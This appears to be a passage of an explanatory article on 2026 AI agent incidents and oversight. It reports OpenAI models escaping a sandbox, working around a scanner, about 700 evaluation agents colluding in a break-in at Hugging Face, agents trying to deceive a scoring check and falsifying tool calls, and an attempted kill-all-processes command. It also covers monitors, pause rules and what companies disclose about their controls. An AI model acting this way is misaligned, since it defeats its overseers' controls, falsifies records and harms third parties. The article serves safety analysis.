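OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, but it published them on GitHub, as the contest's own instructions specify.

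The restriction to Slack was only an instruction, but OpenAI had also set up a sandbox to block outside access. The model spent about an hour getting past the sandbox. Earlier models had given up on posting to GitHub when they met the same restriction, so the sandbox had hardly been tested and had seemed stronger than it was.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method. Several later record entries cite it, including one that Claude Opus 4.7 submitted while another company was evaluating that model.

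OpenAI was monitoring this limited deployment and could read the model's reasoning. In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. After an automatic scanner blocked its first attempt, the model worked around the scanner and said so openly in its comments and reasoning. OpenAI concludes that a series of steps can each look acceptable and still lead to an unacceptable outcome.

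The same could happen to the shop. Suppose the refund agent, while handling one complaint about a kettle, looks up the orders of 400 customers, one at a time. A check applied to each call separately would allow every lookup, because each is ordinary on its own. A monitor that covers the whole sequence has the information needed to flag 400 lookups as too many for one complaint.

After pausing the model, OpenAI built a monitor of this kind. The monitor reviews a session while it runs and can pause the session and alert the user, who may continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also wrote new tests from the failures it had observed, gave users a better view of long sessions, and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, which its models had been worse at. It then restored limited access to the model.

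The evidence that OpenAI's new safeguards work is encouraging but thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of past sessions in which the model had misbehaved, and the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. OpenAI gives no numbers, and a replayed session doesn't always unfold the same way. It rated every missed action as low severity. In one case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines. The low ratings seem to depend partly on luck, because these actions could have done real damage if they had succeeded.

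OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It has also been adjusting the monitor to interrupt less often. It has not published how many of the monitor's alarms are false, which matters because frequent false alarms can lead to approval fatigue.

### The Hugging Face incident

On the day OpenAI published that account, it found evidence linking its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident arose in an internal evaluation of the models' hacking skills, and OpenAI says it didn't affect customer data.

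OpenAI wrote on July 21 that it had intentionally left the safeguards built for the long-running model off for this evaluation. It also ran the evaluation without its usual system prompts and automatic reviewer, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production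 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Software enforced the sandboxes and network restrictions, and both failed. Another important limit was only an instruction. Each agent had to attack a practice target through one specified weakness, and the instructions warned that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI's scoring software didn't check the route. Many agents had the correct answer early, but their reasoning shows that they expected such a check, so they kept looking for ways to satisfy or deceive it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, for this reason, many were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the answer.

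Impossible tasks also contributed. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents had no approved way to report that a task couldn't be done, and OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely in that situation.

#### What OpenAI saw, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
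|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to the evaluation, and on-call staff advise that they don't need to stop it |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected service offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
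| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| July 19 | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence connecting its agents to the break-in |

People at OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks but either didn't recognize their importance or didn't stop the run, so more logging alone wouldn't have solved the problem. The leaders responsible for incident response also didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

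The agents' records weren't fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, all of them small tests. OpenAI says none of the falsification attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received. Developers who rely on traces should store them where the agent can't access them.

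#### Would production safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI says that its production harness and system prompt can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation by more than 100 times. That is a large effect, given that the model itself is unchanged. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and "can" suggests a favorable case. If the same reduction had applied to the attack, 7 agents would have joined it instead of 700. That estimate is uncertain because agents drew one another in. With fewer agents, the attack might have died out, or one persistent agent might have been enough.

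OpenAI also says its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That result may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it knew about this incident before it reviewed the old sessions. An alert did reach staff on June 27, two weeks before the attack, but it did not prevent the attack.

The changes OpenAI made afterwards address both problems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol are trained or evaluated with tools. The monitoring system examines the full sequence of an agent's activity and is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to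 pause the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI also isolated its test environments more strictly, paused some training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported.

A pause rule of this kind suits an attack that develops over days, but it would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds. When an action is both fast and hard to undo, either a check has to come before it or the agent's credentials must not allow it.

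#### How much outsiders could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resemble questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, which were very long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and made errors that the investigators took some time to notice.

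One reader of the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected in the comments to the access terms and called for powers closer to those of the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. METR also wants more, and has proposed that investigators examine which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs caused the behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's claims about its production safeguards would be a good place to start, since nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

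### What companies disclose about their controls

The four cases became known because somebody published an account. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records more systematically what companies disclose about 30 widely used agents. The 30 were chosen from 95 candidates and are general-purpose products that people can use without programming. They include 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are in the sample, but development frameworks are excluded, so the index doesn't compare the levels of access directly.

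Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each product from public information available by the end of 2025. A second person reviewed every entry. Companies had four weeks to send corrections, and four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The researchers didn't test how the agents behave.

| What public information showed | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
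| No documented way to stop it, although it acts autonomously | 4 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| Detailed action records with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarized reasoning without detailed tool records | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |

On some business platforms, the documented stop controls only let the customer stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If a shop's refund agent started paying the wrong people on such a platform, stopping it would also stop the agent that answers questions about delivery.

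These numbers measure what companies disclose. A company may run a sandbox without mentioning it, and a documented sandbox may fail, as OpenAI's did. The Index still helps buyers, because they can't plan to use a stop button that the company doesn't describe. Its data are old for a fast-moving market, so buyers should check the current documentation.

The Index also lists known incidents or security concerns for eight of the 30 agents. One of them, Claude Code, is also the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight safety fields. A product with no known incidents may be safer, or it may have fewer users and less scrutiny.

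### Why these cases can't give failure rates

It would be useful to know whether agents exceed their authority more often on managed services than in hand-written loops. Incident reports can't answer this. If developers run $N$ tasks at one level, a share $q$ of them go seriously wrong, and the public learns of a share $r$ of those failures, the expected number of known incidents is

$$K = N \times q \times r.$$

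Only $K$, the number of known incidents, is visible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frameworks have 2 known incidents and managed services have 8. If frameworks ran 10 million tasks and 1% of their incidents became public, their incident rate is 1 in 50,000 tasks. If managed services ran 200 million tasks and half of their incidents became public, their rate is 1 in 12.5 million. Managed services would then have four times as many known incidents but a rate 250 times lower. Other equally plausible numbers would reverse the result.

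The share of incidents that becomes public probably differs between levels. A team that keeps no logs may never notice a failure, and a provider may notice one in its records but prefer not to publish it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge knowing that their report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Dramatic cases also get more attention. A refund agent that pays $40 to the wrong customer won't make the news, but Crane's story reached 6.5 million views on X, according to Notebookcheck.

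Even a complete list of incidents would be hard to sort by level of abstraction. Cursor is a finished product with its own harness, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran in an evaluation setup that OpenAI doesn't sell. Developers also use different levels for different work. If they use managed services mostly for long tasks with many permissions, those services will have more serious failures per task even if their harness is better.

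A provider could avoid the reporting problem by randomly sampling sessions from each level, having independent reviewers check them for actions beyond the agent's authority, and publishing the results with the total number of sessions. The sample would have to be large. If reviewers found no serious violations in 10,000 sessions, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 300 violations a day for a service that runs a million sessions daily.
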